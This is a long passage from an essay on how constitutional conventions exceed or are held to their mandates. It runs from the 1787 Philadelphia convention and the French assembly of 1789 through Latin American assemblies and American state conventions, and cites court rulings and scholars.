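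In late June the convention voted, by six states to four with one divided, to drop equal state votes in the first chamber. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut then moved to keep them in the second, but his motion failed on a tie on 2 July. A committee worked out a compromise that included equal votes in the second chamber, and the convention adopted it on 16 July by five states to four, with Massachusetts divided. If Delaware's delegates, who voted with the majority, had walked out, the vote would have been four to four and the compromise would have failed. New York could not help the small states because Yates and Lansing had left and Hamilton alone could not cast the state's vote. Yates and Lansing followed their instructions by leaving, but this deprived their side of a vote on the question they cared about most.

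In September the convention entrenched the states' equal vote in the Senate through Article V of the Constitution, on amendments, which provides that no state may lose that equality without its own consent. Partlett treats this provision as Delaware's instruction written into the Constitution.

Delaware had told its delegates to preserve one vote for each state in Congress, and they obeyed only in part, accepting a Congress in which one of the two chambers follows population. Natelson suggests that an instruction about a single-chamber Congress need not apply to a new one with two chambers. This is a fair legal argument, but the legislature had plainly wanted to keep larger states from outvoting Delaware, and the House of Representatives, where Delaware held one of 65 seats, did not prevent that. The University of Chicago Press's *Convention* says that Delaware later had to enlarge its delegates'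 powers, but the credentials contain no such act. Delaware's ratifying convention forgave whatever breach there was by approving the Constitution unanimously.

It is also unclear how much Delaware's instruction contributed. New Jersey's delegates had no such order and fought just as hard for equal votes. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina thought their legal objections were a bargaining position: "Give New Jersey an equal vote, and she will dismiss her scruples." The instruction probably made Delaware's threat to leave more credible in May, which helped delay a decision until the small states had organised. After that, the outcome depended on the small states' votes.

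### Nine conventions instead of thirteen legislatures

The delegates would have done little harm by drafting more than their mandate allowed if they had then sent the new constitution to Congress and the thirteen legislatures, because any state could have stopped it. They removed that protection by changing the rule for ratification.

The delegates first moved ratification from the state legislatures to conventions elected for the purpose. The University of Groningen's *Method of Ratification (July 23)* records Mason's argument that legislatures owed their existence to the state constitutions and had no power to change them. He also feared that a later legislature could repeal what an earlier one had ratified. Ellsworth replied that the legislatures had ratified the Articles of Confederation without complaint, and that he expected more from them than from the people. By the end of August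 the delegates were also discussing tactics. Madison said the legislatures would resist the new system because they would lose power under it, and Rufus King of Massachusetts said that dropping the requirement for conventions was "equivalent to giving up the business altogether".

The delegates then chose how many states would have to ratify. Madison's *Friday, August 31* records that only Maryland wanted thirteen, that ten lost by seven states to four, and that nine won by eight to three. Mason favoured nine because the Articles had required that many for all great decisions, so people were used to it. Natelson gives another reason, that any nine states would contain a majority of the people. This holds for the Constitution's first allotment of House seats, in which the four largest delegations had 32 of the 65 seats, leaving 33 for the other nine states. But Madison had proposed a formula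 based on those 33 seats, and the convention chose nine states instead. Roger Sherman of Connecticut had warned in the same debate against holding out "a breach of faith" to states that might not agree.

Finally, the delegates dropped the requirement for Congress's agreement. The draft provided for laying the Constitution before Congress "for their approbation", and on 31 August they struck out those words by eight states to three. Gerry tried to reverse this on 10 September. Hamilton, who wanted a stronger government than almost any other delegate, agreed with him that it was wrong to bypass Congress and to let nine states replace the existing government. Hamilton proposed asking Congress first, then the legislatures, and letting each state convention decide whether nine states would be enough. Wilson called it "worse than folly" to depend on Rhode Island's members of Congress. Thomas FitzSimons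 of Pennsylvania said the delegates had removed the words to spare Congress from acting inconsistently with the Articles, and his colleague George Clymer said that Hamilton's plan "equally involved a breach of the Articles of Confederation". Hamilton's motion lost by ten states to one, according to Madison in *Monday, September 10*.

This debate is the best evidence against the convention, because supporters of the plan described it as a breach while they were voting for it. The commissions are further evidence. Nine of the twelve legislatures, which sent 42 of the 55 delegates, had told their delegates to report a plan that would take effect when Congress had agreed to it and the states had confirmed it. Judging the delegates by their commissions therefore clears most of them of drafting too much, but finds most of them at fault for changing how the plan would be ratified. The commissions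 did leave some room on who had to confirm the plan, since "confirmed by the several States" does not have to mean confirmed by legislatures, or even by all thirteen states. But Article XIII required confirmation by all thirteen legislatures, and only Congress and those legislatures could alter it.

Madison conceded in *Federalist No. 40* that on ratification the convention had "departed from the tenor of their commission". He thought this the most plausible of the objections and noted that opponents seldom pressed it. He excused the departure by arguing that a unanimity requirement would have let one state, with a sixtieth of the population, defeat the other twelve. He meant Rhode Island, which had sent no delegates to Philadelphia.

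Another defence treats the Articles as a treaty. Natelson compares the old Congress to the council of NATO, whose member states may negotiate with each other outside it. But states that have promised not to change a treaty without unanimous consent have limited their freedom to replace it. Paterson made this point in June when he argued that the states could only undo unanimously what they had done unanimously. Madison answered that under the law of nations, one party's breach of any article releases the others. Many states had failed to pay what they owed Congress, so if Madison was right, the Articles no longer bound the states. Ellsworth thought this doctrine highly dangerous and wanted the delegates to treat the Confederation as still in force. They continued to rely on it when they sent their draft to Congress and asked the existing legislatures to call the ratifying conventions.

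### Ratification as a cure

The delegates signed the Constitution on 17 September 1787. In Congress, Richard Henry Lee of Virginia objected that Article XIII let Congress amend a confederacy of thirteen states but not create one of nine. On 28 September Congress unanimously sent the draft to the state legislatures for them to submit to conventions, but gave no opinion on its merits. The states then acted on it over more than two and a half years.

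| State | Date of ratification | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 7 December 1787 | 30–0 |
| Pennsylvania | 12 December 1787 | 46–23 |
| New Jersey | 18 December 1787 | 38–0 |
| Georgia | 2 January 1788 | 26–0 |
| Connecticut | 9 January 1788 | 128–40 |
| Massachusetts | 6 February 1788 | 187–168 |
| Maryland | 28 April 1788 | 63–11 |
| South Carolina | 23 May 1788 | 149–73 |
| New Hampshire | 21 June 1788 | 57–47 |
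| Virginia | 25 June 1788 | 89–79 |
| New York | 26 July 1788 | 30–27 |
| North Carolina | 21 November 1789 | 194–77 |
| Rhode Island | 29 May 1790 | 34–32 |

New Hampshire's vote put the Constitution into effect. When the new Congress met in March 1789, eleven states had ratified. North Carolina's first convention had declined to ratify in August 1788, and Rhode Island had rejected the Constitution in a popular vote that its supporters boycotted. The old rule of unanimity would have prevented the new government from forming in 1789.

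Farris argues that the process was still lawful because all thirteen legislatures approved the new method when they called their ratifying conventions. Every convention did meet with its legislature's help, and Congress passed the draft on. But a legislature that called a convention did not necessarily agree that nine states could form a new government without the others, and some of its members may have hoped that the convention would vote no. In Pennsylvania, a crowd dragged two absent assemblymen to their seats to make up the quorum needed to call a convention. Article XIII required consent before the change, but Rhode Island's legislature did not call its convention until January 1790, when the new government had been at work for most of a year.

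The usual answer to these objections is Wilson's claim that the convention could propose anything and conclude nothing, which is largely right as a statement of law. Partlett points out that the convention could not dissolve Congress or call the ratifying conventions itself, as a French assembly might have done, and that no state came under the Constitution without its own consent. This answers most of the complaint about drafting because, as the agency argument holds, the people could still refuse.

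Lansing replied to Wilson that "any act whatever of so respectable a body must have a great effect", and the ratifications proved him right. The convention had determined what would happen to states that refused. In New York, Anti-Federalists won about two thirds of the seats in the ratifying convention, yet it approved the Constitution by three votes. Ten states had already ratified, so refusing meant staying outside the union, whereas under the old unanimity rule New York could have voted no and kept the existing union. Other considerations also influenced the New York delegates, including a promise to press for a second general convention to consider amendments.

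The convention also gave the state conventions only the choice to accept or reject the whole text. Randolph wanted them to propose amendments for a second general convention to consider, but the delegates refused. Massachusetts got around this in February 1788 by ratifying the text while recommending amendments. Several later conventions did the same, and their demands led to the Bill of Rights. The people's power to judge the draft was thus more than a formality, though they had to use it in a way the delegates had not offered.

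Madison wrote that the people's approval would "blot out antecedent errors and irregularities". The University of Chicago Press's collection, which says plainly that the convention "had acted beyond its authority", describes Madison's argument as the one on which the Constitution's supporters finally relied. It works well for the commissions, because Virginia's voters could forgive their delegates for exceeding Virginia's instructions, and did so by electing a convention that ratified. It works less well for Article XIII, which was a promise among the states. Only Rhode Island could release Virginia from what Virginia had promised it. Rhode Island's convention finally agreed, by two votes, just after the United States Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with the state.

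## How did some assemblies throw off their limits?

The Philadelphia delegates changed the ratification rule but left every existing government in place while the states decided. The French assembly of 1789 began to govern before it had a draft constitution, and two centuries later assemblies in Colombia, Venezuela and Ecuador cut short or closed the sitting legislatures. Assemblies in Bolivia and Nepal fought narrower limits, on voting in Bolivia and on time in Nepal. In most of these cases the limit failed because someone outside the assembly declined to enforce it, and in Colombia and Ecuador this happened before the assembly met.

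### France, 1789

Louis XVI convened the French deputies and the constituencies elected them, but the two wanted different things. The king needed deputies who could agree to taxes and loans on the spot, so his electoral rules of January 1789 told the constituencies to give them general and sufficient powers. Many constituencies gave them imperative mandates instead. These included orders on the royal veto and on voting by estate, and some forbade any vote on taxes until the country had a constitution.

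The Estates-General opened on 5 May and was deadlocked for five weeks over whether the three orders should check their credentials together. On 10 June the Third Estate invited the other two to join it in a single body, as Partlett recounts, and on 17 June it renamed itself the National Assembly. The same day it declared the existing taxes illegal, because the nation had never consented to them, but authorised them for as long as it remained in session. This first use of legislative power was shrewd, since a king who dissolved the assembly would lose the legal basis for his revenue. On 20 June the deputies found their hall locked, met in a tennis court and swore not to separate until France had a constitution.

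Louis replied on 23 June by annulling the decrees of 17 June and ordering the estates to meet separately. In the same speech he cancelled the imperative mandates and announced that future constituencies could give their deputies only advice. Cancelling the mandates weakened his order to meet separately. Mandates to vote by order were the main reason many nobles gave for staying out of the new assembly, so the king had removed a restraint that did not depend on his own authority.

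The Third Estate stayed in its seats after the king left, and nobody removed it. His limit failed on 27 June, when he told the remaining clergy and nobles to join. Some nobles still felt bound by their mandates and asked their constituents for new powers, but on 8 July the assembly decided that their scruples could not hold up its work. The king was gathering troops around Paris, perhaps to reverse these changes, but the rising of 14 July left him unable to do so.

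The mandates delayed the assembly in its first weeks and probably changed little after that. In September the deputies gave the king only a power to delay laws, despite the mandates that called for an absolute veto. By then they were also legislating on many other subjects. In August they had declared that nobody could exercise authority that did not come directly from the nation, which gave them grounds to displace any institution older than the assembly. By the end of the year they had abolished the three estates and the provinces, and suspended the parlements, the old high courts.

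### Colombia, 1990–91

Colombia's conveners wrote a very careful mandate. Under the 1886 constitution only Congress could make amendments, a rule voters confirmed in a 1957 plebiscite. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down Congress's attempt to delegate that power to an assembly, which left reformers with no lawful way to convene one. In March 1990 a student movement asked voters to cast an extra, unofficial ballot calling for an assembly. Indepaz's *La constituyente de 1991* (2013) traces the present constitution to that campaign and to the peace agreement with the M-19 guerrillas, who had made an assembly one of their terms.

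The government then used its emergency powers to have officials count votes for an assembly at the presidential election of 27 May 1990, and more than 88 percent were in favour. The new president, César Gaviria, negotiated the terms with the main parties. Presidencia de la República de Colombia's *Decreto 1926 de 1990* (1990), issued on 24 August, set out the result. It listed the permitted subjects under ten headings, in such detail that one item concerned the powers mayors of large cities could delegate. The assembly could not change the terms of office of officials elected that year, the country's treaty obligations or the republican system of government. It would have 150 days, after which it had to send a single text to the Supreme Court, which would decide whether the reform kept to the list.

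That last provision amounted to certification. The parties behind the agreement had won more than 96 percent of the vote in May, and the ballot for 9 December stated that the assembly's competence "will be limited" to what they had agreed. The mandate therefore had the parties' support, would soon have the voters' support, and named a court to enforce it.

On 9 October 1990 Colombia's Supreme Court upheld most of the decree but struck out the limits on subjects. In the spirit of Sieyès, it held that the nation has no limits except those it sets itself. This was a strange ground for the ruling, because the December ballot would have asked the nation to set those limits. The court could have ordered a separate question on the list of subjects. Without one, voters would have had to accept a list written by four party organisations to get any assembly at all, though most referendums present voters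 with a similar package. After the ruling, the government printed a shorter ballot that gave only the dates of the session.

The limit on subject matter had failed four months before Colombia's delegates took their seats on 5 February 1991. Gaviria Trujillo, in *Palabras del señor Presidente de la República*, told them they could take up any subject but insisted that the rest of the decree stood. In May they declared that no court could review their acts. In June their leaders agreed with the president to end the term of the Congress elected in March 1990, the first thing the August agreement had barred them from changing. *Elecciones y reforma política en Colombia (1990-1991)* describes the elections of 27 October 1991, which replaced the dissolved Congress and were held alongside the first popular vote for governors.

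Plaintiffs in three lawsuits later asked the courts to undo parts of this. One argued that voters had called an assembly to reform the constitution, so the assembly had no power to abolish it. Another, the constitutional lawyer Luis Carlos Sáchica, called the ban on judicial review a coup d'état. In *Sentencia No. C-544/92* (1992), the Corte Constitucional declined to rule, reasoning that it makes no sense to question a new constitution's validity once it has replaced the old one and taken effect. The 1991 constitution had created the court, so the judges would have been ruling on the court's own creation.

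The assembly could hardly have exceeded its mandate in law, since the Supreme Court had already taken that mandate away. It did break a political agreement, but most of the parties to it took part in breaking it.

### Venezuela, 1999

Venezuela's judges did the reverse. They imposed a limit before the vote and gave it up afterwards.

Hugo Chávez called a referendum on a constituent assembly on 2 February 1999, the day he took office as president. The 1961 constitution did not provide for such an assembly. It allowed general reform through Congress and then a referendum, but Chávez's supporters were a minority in Congress. Negretto (2013) argues in *The Constituent Dilemma in Latin America* that popular presidents may choose a legal break simply because they cannot control the amendment process.

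The Supreme Court had opened the way on 19 January by ruling that the government could consult voters on the question, but it then tried to control what would follow. On 18 March it ruled against a ballot question that would have let the president set the assembly's rules, so voters had to approve the rules too. On 13 April it ordered the removal of a phrase that described the assembly as an "original" power, a term for a power that no existing law can limit. Voters approved the assembly and its rules on 25 April, though well over half of the electorate did not vote. The rules gave the assembly 180 days, required it to respect treaties and democratic guarantees, and required a second referendum on the finished text.

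Voters chose individual candidates in the election of 25 July, and Chávez's supporters won more than 90 percent of the seats with a far smaller share of the vote. The assembly met in early August and claimed in its own statutes the original power that the court had struck from the ballot. It gave itself authority to limit or end the work of any public body. On 19 August it declared an emergency in the judiciary and set up a commission that could dismiss judges. On 25 August it confined Congress to a few functions.

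The limit failed on 23 August, when a majority of the Supreme Court accepted the judicial emergency. Cecilia Sosa, the court's president, resigned and said that the court had committed suicide to avoid being murdered. On 14 October the remaining judges held that the rules voters had approved in April ranked above the 1961 constitution, so nobody could invoke the old constitution against the assembly. By that reasoning the April rules should still have bound the assembly, but the court did not enforce them either.

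The assembly easily got round even the referendum, the only outside check left. Voters approved the constitution on 15 December. A week later the assembly adopted a separate transition decree that had not been put to them. The decree dissolved the existing Congress and Supreme Court, and the assembly then chose their replacements.

### Ecuador, 2007–08

Rafael Correa's government avoided this kind of litigation by putting the disputed words in the referendum question. On 15 April 2007 about 82 percent of voters approved an assembly "with full powers" to transform the institutions of the state and write a new constitution. Correa's movement won 80 of the 130 seats. On its first day, 29 November, the assembly declared its decisions superior to all other law, threatened to dismiss judges who accepted challenges to them, sent Congress into recess and took over lawmaking.

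It is hard to identify a limit that this exceeded. The voters had set two conditions, a maximum of 240 days including an extension and a referendum on the text, and the assembly met both. Alberto Acosta, its president, resigned in June 2008 because he wanted more time for debate and his party refused. The assembly passed the draft in July and voters approved it in September. A strict reader could say that power to transform institutions does not include power to pass ordinary laws or threaten judges. But the phrase "full powers" gives that reading little support, and anyone who thinks a popular mandate can bind an assembly must also accept that it can free one from limits.

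The old constitution's limits on how it could be changed did fail in Ecuador, before the referendum. Congress resisted Correa's plan and tried to remove the head of the electoral tribunal. In March 2007 the tribunal responded by dismissing 57 of the 100 members of Congress for obstructing the vote. Substitutes took their seats, which removed the majority that might have stopped the process. When the Constitutional Tribunal ordered the return of most of the dismissed members in April, Congress removed that court's judges.

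### Bolivia, 2006–09

Bolivia's process began legally, and Negretto contrasts it with the other three South American cases because Congress amended the constitution in 2004 to allow an assembly, then passed an enabling act in 2006. The act required a two-thirds vote for the new text, followed by a referendum. The Movement for Socialism (MAS), the party of President Evo Morales, won 137 of the 255 seats, a majority but 33 short of two thirds.

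The assembly opened in Sucre on 6 August 2006 and spent its first six months arguing over the two-thirds rule. MAS argued that the assembly held original power and could set its own procedure. In November it pushed through a rule that required two thirds for the final text but only a simple majority for most of its contents. Opposition politicians went on hunger strike, and crowds filled the squares of the eastern cities. In February 2007 the sides agreed to require two thirds for each article and to hold a referendum on any that fell short. Negretto uses the conflict to illustrate the problem with such rules, which protect minorities but also let conservative forces veto reform.

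The enabling act required the votes of two thirds of the members *present*, and the dispute came to center on that word. Late in November, with the opposition absent and riots in Sucre over where the seat of government should be, the majority moved to a military school and approved the draft in outline. Three people died in the fighting. On 9 December, 164 delegates attended the final vote in Oruro. Two thirds of the full assembly of 255 would have been 170 votes, but two thirds of those present was only 110, so MAS could now meet the threshold by itself. The majority had followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose, which was to make the two sides agree.

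The assembly broke its limit at Oruro, but the draft still had to go to a referendum that only Congress could call, and the opposition controlled the Senate. In February 2008 government supporters kept opposition members out of the chamber while the rest voted to hold the referendum, but the electoral court refused to hold it on that basis. After violence in September, the parties negotiated in Congress and in October changed roughly a hundred of the draft's 411 articles. The new limit on the size of landholdings would not apply to existing ones. Morales agreed that his current term would count toward the term limit, so he could stand only once more. About 61 percent of voters approved the revised text in January 2009.

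Nothing in the enabling act allowed Congress to rewrite the assembly's draft, so the settlement that repaired one breach was arguably another. *The Trouble with Constituent Power in Latin America* argues that the rules were "bruised and even broken at key points" but plausibly kept Morales from writing a constitution alone. The October changes support this judgment, and so does what happened to one of them. In 2013 the Constitutional Tribunal found that Morales's first term did not count toward the term limit after all, and he stood again the next year.

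### Nepal, 2008–12

Nepal's first assembly fell short of its mandate rather than exceeding it. At its first meeting, on 28 May 2008, it carried out its one firm instruction on content, voting 560 to 4 to implement the abolition of the monarchy that the interim constitution had already declared. But it could not finish writing the new constitution.

Nepal's Constituent Assembly had a two-year deadline under the interim constitution, which parliament could amend by a two-thirds vote. The assembly's 601 delegates also sat as parliament, so they could move their own deadline. They extended it by a year in May 2010, then three more times in 2011, by three, three and six months. The limit failed with the first extension, and each extension made the next easier to justify because people did not want to waste the work already done.

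In November 2011 Nepal's Supreme Court restored the limit by ruling that the next extension must be the last, and in May 2012 it blocked a government plan for another. The parties were still divided over whether to draw the new federal provinces along ethnic lines, and the assembly's term ran out on 27 May without a constitution, four years after it began. A second assembly completed a constitution in 2015, but its substance came largely from a deal among a few party leaders.

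### Are conventions the problem?

Gabriel Negretto, a political scientist who has compared these South American cases, thinks the type of body matters. In *Democratic Constitution-Making Bodies* (2018), he disputes the traditional view that an assembly elected only to write a constitution is better for the task than a legislature. He examines the virtues that theorists claim for such conventions, their history in the United States, and recent Latin American countries that replaced a constitution under democratic rule. He concludes that conventions often overstep their mandate by claiming to express the unbound power of the people. That claim brings them into conflict with existing institutions, and a dominant party can use it to legitimise its capture of the state.

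Landau (2013) reaches a similar view in *Constitution-Making Gone Wrong* by asking how to avoid the worst outcome instead of how to reach the best. He warns that wide participation and a specialised assembly, which most advisers recommend, may make a disaster more likely. Partlett, in *The Dangers of Popular Constitution-Making*, similarly found that several post-communist countries in central and eastern Europe built working constitutional courts after drafting their constitutions in inherited parliaments, while presidents further east used referendums and conventions to impose authoritarian texts.

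The cases support the second half of Negretto's argument more clearly than the first. Conventions claimed unbound power in all four countries, but a court had released Colombia's delegates from their limits, and voters had released Ecuador's. The claim alone did not lead to capture, since Colombia's assembly made it as flatly as Venezuela's did and was not captured. Venezuela and Ecuador both had a single party with enough seats to act on the claim. These cases are too few to clearly separate the effect of a convention from the effect of the majority inside it, but Hungary's 2011 constitution suggests that the majority matters more, because a dominant party there got what it wanted through an ordinary parliament.

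Joshua Braver, who defends some of these processes, objects that the critics offer no realistic alternative. In *Putting Abusive Constitutionalism and Populism in Perspective* he argues that citizens saw their congresses as tools of entrenched interests: drug cartels in Colombia, oil barons in Venezuela and great landowners in Bolivia. In his view, only an elected assembly had the standing to write a new constitution, and where the old text did not provide for one, there was no legal way to call it. *The Transformative Potential of Constituent Power* similarly describes such movements as attempts to force an opening where institutional channels are missing. Negretto concedes much of this, writing that in all four countries citizens and much of the elite broadly agreed beforehand that the old constitution had failed.

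The objection justifies calling an assembly, most clearly in Colombia, where the court's rulings had closed every other route. It does less to justify what some assemblies did once they met. Venezuela had an unused procedure for general reform, and voters had elected its Congress only nine months before the assembly curbed it. In Bolivia, where Braver says Congress had been just as discredited, a newly elected Congress stayed open and eventually negotiated the text that voters approved. An unpopular legislature may therefore be a useful check on an assembly even if it is unfit to write the constitution itself.

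### Colombia and Venezuela compared

| Assembly | Largest group | Vote needed for the text | Who could still block it | The sitting legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, 1991 | Liberals, 25 of 70 elected seats | Majority | Nobody | Term cut short, new election within four months |
| Venezuela, 1999 | Chávez's supporters, over 90% | Majority | Voters | Curbed, then abolished by decree |
| Ecuador, 2007–08 | Correa's movement, 80 of 130 | Majority | Voters | Sent into recess and never recalled |
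| Bolivia, 2006–09 | MAS, 137 of 255 | Two thirds of those present | Congress, then voters | Stayed and revised the draft |

On paper, Colombia's assembly was the freest of the four. It did not have to hold a referendum or satisfy a court, and it could pass its text by a majority. Yet it produced the most broadly shared constitution. Negretto credits Gaviria's conciliatory attitude, because Gaviria invited all the political forces to settle the rules and basic contents instead of using the public's enthusiasm to benefit his own party, as Chávez and Correa did.

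Gaviria's attitude mattered most in the bargaining of August 1990, before anyone knew who would win seats. The parties agreed that Colombians would vote for lists in one national constituency, which allowed small groups to win seats wherever their supporters lived. According to doc.surf's *Constituent Assembly of Colombia*, the Liberals came first with 25 delegates, ahead of 19 for the M-19, which had recently disarmed, and 11 for a conservative breakaway movement. Indigenous peoples, Protestants and a left-wing party won two seats each. No group could pass anything alone, and the three largest shared the assembly's presidency. The Supreme Court had struck out the limits on what the delegates could write but kept the voting rule, which restrained them by dividing the seats, as the list of subjects was supposed to do.

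Venezuela's voting system gave one side nearly every seat, so opponents inside the assembly were too few to hold it to the April rules once the court stopped enforcing them.

The difference shows in what each assembly did for the people who controlled it. Colombia's delegates barred themselves from standing in the October election and banned presidents from ever being re-elected. The Liberals won the new Congress anyway. Venezuela's delegates lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and allowed immediate re-election, which the old constitution had forbidden. One can read too much into this contrast, because a country whose rivals can strike a bargain may be heading for a better result whatever procedure it uses. Negretto's larger study, *Constitution Making and Liberal Democracy*, has the same difficulty. It covers every democratic constitution-making episode from 1900 to 2015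 and finds preliminary support for the idea that inclusive agreements among political elites strengthen liberal democracy, mostly in a constitution's early years.

The two countries' delegates also left different rules for future assemblies. The Venezuelan delegates had protected them from obstruction, and in 2017 President Nicolás Maduro, facing a hostile legislature, called one without first asking voters. It took over lawmaking, sat for more than three years and never produced a constitution. *Constitution-Making and Authoritarianism in Venezuela* (Landau, 2018) presents both Venezuelan assemblies as steps in the country's slide into authoritarian rule. The Colombian delegates, who had been freed from their own list of subjects, required Congress to pass a law fixing the competence, term and composition of any future assembly. At least a third of all registered voters must then approve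 calling it. Colombia has not called one since.

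## What keeps American state conventions within their terms?

Long before Colombia required voters to approve calling an assembly, American states had arrived at a similar arrangement through practice and lawsuits. Their courts came to hold that voters can bind a convention to a limited task, but also that voters can accept a draft that goes beyond it, which makes the limit weaker than it looks.

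*Explaining the Prevalence of State Constitutional Conventions in the Nineteenth and Twentieth Centuries* (Dinan 2022) counts 250 state conventions since 1776. Other scholars count 233 or 236, partly because they disagree about which early assemblies and pre-statehood meetings to include. Most of the 250 provide little evidence about mandates. Seventy-seven met to write a state's first constitution. Another 50 met because of the Civil War, to leave the Union, to rejoin it or to undo the changes that rejoining had required. Periodic referendums, court orders and other devices that bypassed the legislature produced 41 more. Legislatures chose to call the remaining 82 for other reasons.

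Sixteen of those 82 conventions were limited to a list of permitted subjects, and 14 of the 16 met after 1940. Dinan names four others whose delegates could discuss anything except certain protected topics. Claims about how well such limits work therefore rest on about twenty cases. Legislators usually dislike conventions because a convention may weaken the legislature or redraw its districts. A limit can make them willing to call one.

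### How a limited convention works

The process normally has four steps. The legislature drafts the terms, and the voters approve them in the call, the vote to hold the convention. The voters then elect delegates and later accept or reject what the delegates propose.

New Jersey followed all four steps in 1947. According to Partlett, the enabling act declared that the people could impose binding restrictions on their delegates, and it ruled out any change to county boundaries. Dinan notes that the terms also barred delegates from changing the apportionment of legislative seats. Each county had one senator whatever its population, so the two limits protected the small counties. The delegates respected both, and voters ratified the new constitution that November. The unequal senate lasted until the 1960s, when the US Supreme Court required districts of equal population and a court ruling led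 New Jersey to hold another convention, in 1966.

### Conventions that claimed full power

Some earlier conventions had recognised no limits. In 1832 a South Carolina convention declared federal tariffs void and authorised the legislature to require oaths. When a militia officer challenged the resulting oath, the state's lawyer argued that no court could review a convention's acts. Justice Johnson, one of the judges who struck down the oath, replied that under this theory the delegates could have transferred South Carolinians' allegiance to "the grand Turk, or the Emperor of Russia".

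The secession conventions of 1860–61 acted on the same theory and did more than vote to leave the Union. South Carolina's convention stayed in session and created an executive council that displaced the elected government, declared martial law and began to confiscate property. Texas's convention removed Governor Sam Houston for supporting the Union. The Arkansas convention ordered $2 million in war bonds and put a new constitution into force without a popular vote.

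Pennsylvania's judges had these events in mind when the state's convention finished its work in 1873. The delegates had passed an ordinance naming five election commissioners to run the vote on their draft in Philadelphia, although the state already had officials to do this. In *Wells v. Bain* the state supreme court struck the ordinance down before the vote. A convention that chooses who counts the votes on its own draft weakens the main check on its power, the popular vote.

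In *Wood's Appeal* (1874), a lower court had reasoned that no legislature could restrain a convention once it had lawfully met. The state supreme court rejected this, saying that the central fallacy was treating the convention and the people as identical. The supreme court had been willing to stop the convention in December 1873, but a few months later it let the lower court's decree stand because voters had by then ratified the new constitution.

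Courts have continued to restrain conventions that try to govern. Alabama's supreme court struck down a convention's ordinance creating a courthouse in 1905, and New Mexico's supreme court stopped a convention from ordering the legislature to pay out money in 1969. In 1972 Montana's supreme court held that a convention could not spend public funds on voter education without authority from its enabling act. None of these measures went to a popular vote, so nobody could argue that the people had approved them.

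### Kentucky and Virginia break their terms

Kentucky's convention of 1890–91 submitted its draft to the voters, who approved it in August 1891. In September the delegates met again, made many changes and proclaimed the altered text as the constitution. Opponents sued because the voters had not approved the changes. In *Miller v. Johnson* (1892) Kentucky's highest court refused to overturn the constitution, reasoning that the other branches of government and the people had already accepted it and were living under it.

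Virginia's convention of 1901–02 was supposed to submit its draft constitution to the voters, but the delegates proclaimed it in force in July 1902 without a popular vote. One of the convention's main aims was to take the vote from Black citizens, and the existing electorate included many of the people it meant to exclude. In *Taylor v. Commonwealth* (1903) the state's highest court upheld the constitution, pointing out that officials had sworn to support it, that thousands of people had registered to vote under it and that no rival government existed.

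This kind of acceptance is a poor substitute for ratification. The Virginia court treated voter registrations as consent, but only people who qualified under the new rules could register, and many likely opponents had lost the vote. The ruling also favors conventions that put their constitutions into effect before a case reaches court, because by then they have produced the evidence of acceptance they need. The judges in both cases were mainly unwilling to declare their state's whole government unlawful, and neither court said that the delegates had been entitled to act as they did. Later courts were firmer when a ruling would not have had that effect. In 1947 Kentucky's highest court held that the legislature could require a convention to submit its work to a referendum.

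### A convention for soldiers' votes

Virginia's 1902 poll tax led to the state's best-known limited convention. In 1944 the legislature tried to let members of the armed forces vote without paying the tax or registering, but the courts found that this violated the state constitution. An ordinary amendment had to pass two legislatures with an election between them, which would have taken too long for the 1945 elections. The legislature therefore proposed a convention with power to exempt members of the armed forces from these requirements in wartime and to cancel the poll taxes they owed. The delegates could not lift the tax for anyone else.

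The act justified this limit on the grounds that citizens away at war could not take part in debating wider changes. Virginia Places' *1945 Constitution of Virginia Amendments* gives a less flattering reason: the Byrd Organization, the political machine that ran the state, did not want to give anyone a chance to abolish the poll tax for all voters.

Virginia's comptroller doubted the validity of an act calling a limited constitutional convention and refused to pay the convention's costs without a ruling. The argument against the act was that the state constitution provided for one general question, whether to hold a convention to revise it, so the legislature could not restrict the question or the answer. In *Staples v. Gilmer* (1945), six of the seven judges of the Supreme Court of Virginia upheld the act. They reasoned that the legislature had only proposed the terms and that the voters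 would make them binding by voting yes. In their view, if the people could revise the whole constitution through a convention, they could also choose to revise only a part. The judges quoted Allen Caperton Braxton, a member of the 1901–02 convention, on the people's right to appoint an agent for a particular service.

This reasoning depends on voters knowing what they are approving. The judges relied on a 1935 Rhode Island opinion, which held that the legislature must set the conditions before the election and publicise them. Virginia printed a summary of the terms on the ballot. The limit also mattered more than usual, because the act let the delegates proclaim their amendments without a final popular vote. Pozen (2024), in *The Common Law of Constitutional Conventions*, identifies Louisiana's 1921 convention as the last to avoid such a vote, overlooking Virginia's later one.

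A legislature has a weaker case for enforcing limits on a convention if it set them without asking the voters. Pozen quotes a 1973 survey by Henry Levine, which found that for over sixty years state courts had, with one arguable exception, treated conventions as bound by the voters' mandate but not by the legislature's own restrictions.

### Tennessee and the ratified excess

Tennessee wrote limits on conventions into its constitution. In 1946 its attorney general had advised that a convention was sovereign once it met and that the legislature could not leave it "hamstrung" and "hogtied". The state supreme court took the opposite view in 1949. A 1953 convention then added a clause that kept any amendment from taking effect "unless within the limitations of the call" and ratified by the voters. As written, the clause blocked a proposal outside those limits even if the voters ratified it.

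The legislature made full use of this power in 1968, when it put five calls to the voters. They rejected four and approved one, on property tax, by a majority of more than 120,000, according to *Illustration Design Group, Inc. v. McCanless* (1970). The approved call was almost a draft of the amendment. It required delegates to divide real property into four classes and set the tax assessment for each within a stated range, such as 25 to 35 percent of value for homes and 35 to 45 percent for commercial property.

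The convention of 1971 kept the four classes but added that residential property with two or more rental units would count as commercial. It set the assessment at 25 percent for homes and 40 percent for commercial property, so at the same tax rate the owner of an apartment building would pay 60 percent more than if it had counted as residential. The voters ratified the change in August 1972. Landlords sued, arguing that the delegates had exceeded the call by creating a fifth class.

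A Memphis judge ruled that a convention had illegally exceeded a limit the voters had approved, and that their later approval could not make its proposal legal. The Supreme Court of Tennessee reversed his decision in *Snow v. City of Memphis* (1975). Partlett cites the case for the rule that ratification can cure a proposal that exceeds its limits, but the court did not find that the delegates had exceeded any binding limit. It held that a call can confine a convention to the subject of a particular section but cannot control what it proposes on that subject. More detailed instructions were "gratuitous advice", even though the voters had approved them.

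The judges reasoned mainly that delegates bound by such a detailed call would merely rubber-stamp the legislature's draft. This is a fair worry, but the 1953 clause made no exception for detailed limits, and the whole call had appeared on the ballot. Timing also seems to have mattered. In 1970, before the delegates were elected, the same court had upheld the call and emphasised that the convention had to stay within it. By 1975 the voters had ratified the amendment, and the judges called that vote "the most significant action in the entire amending process".

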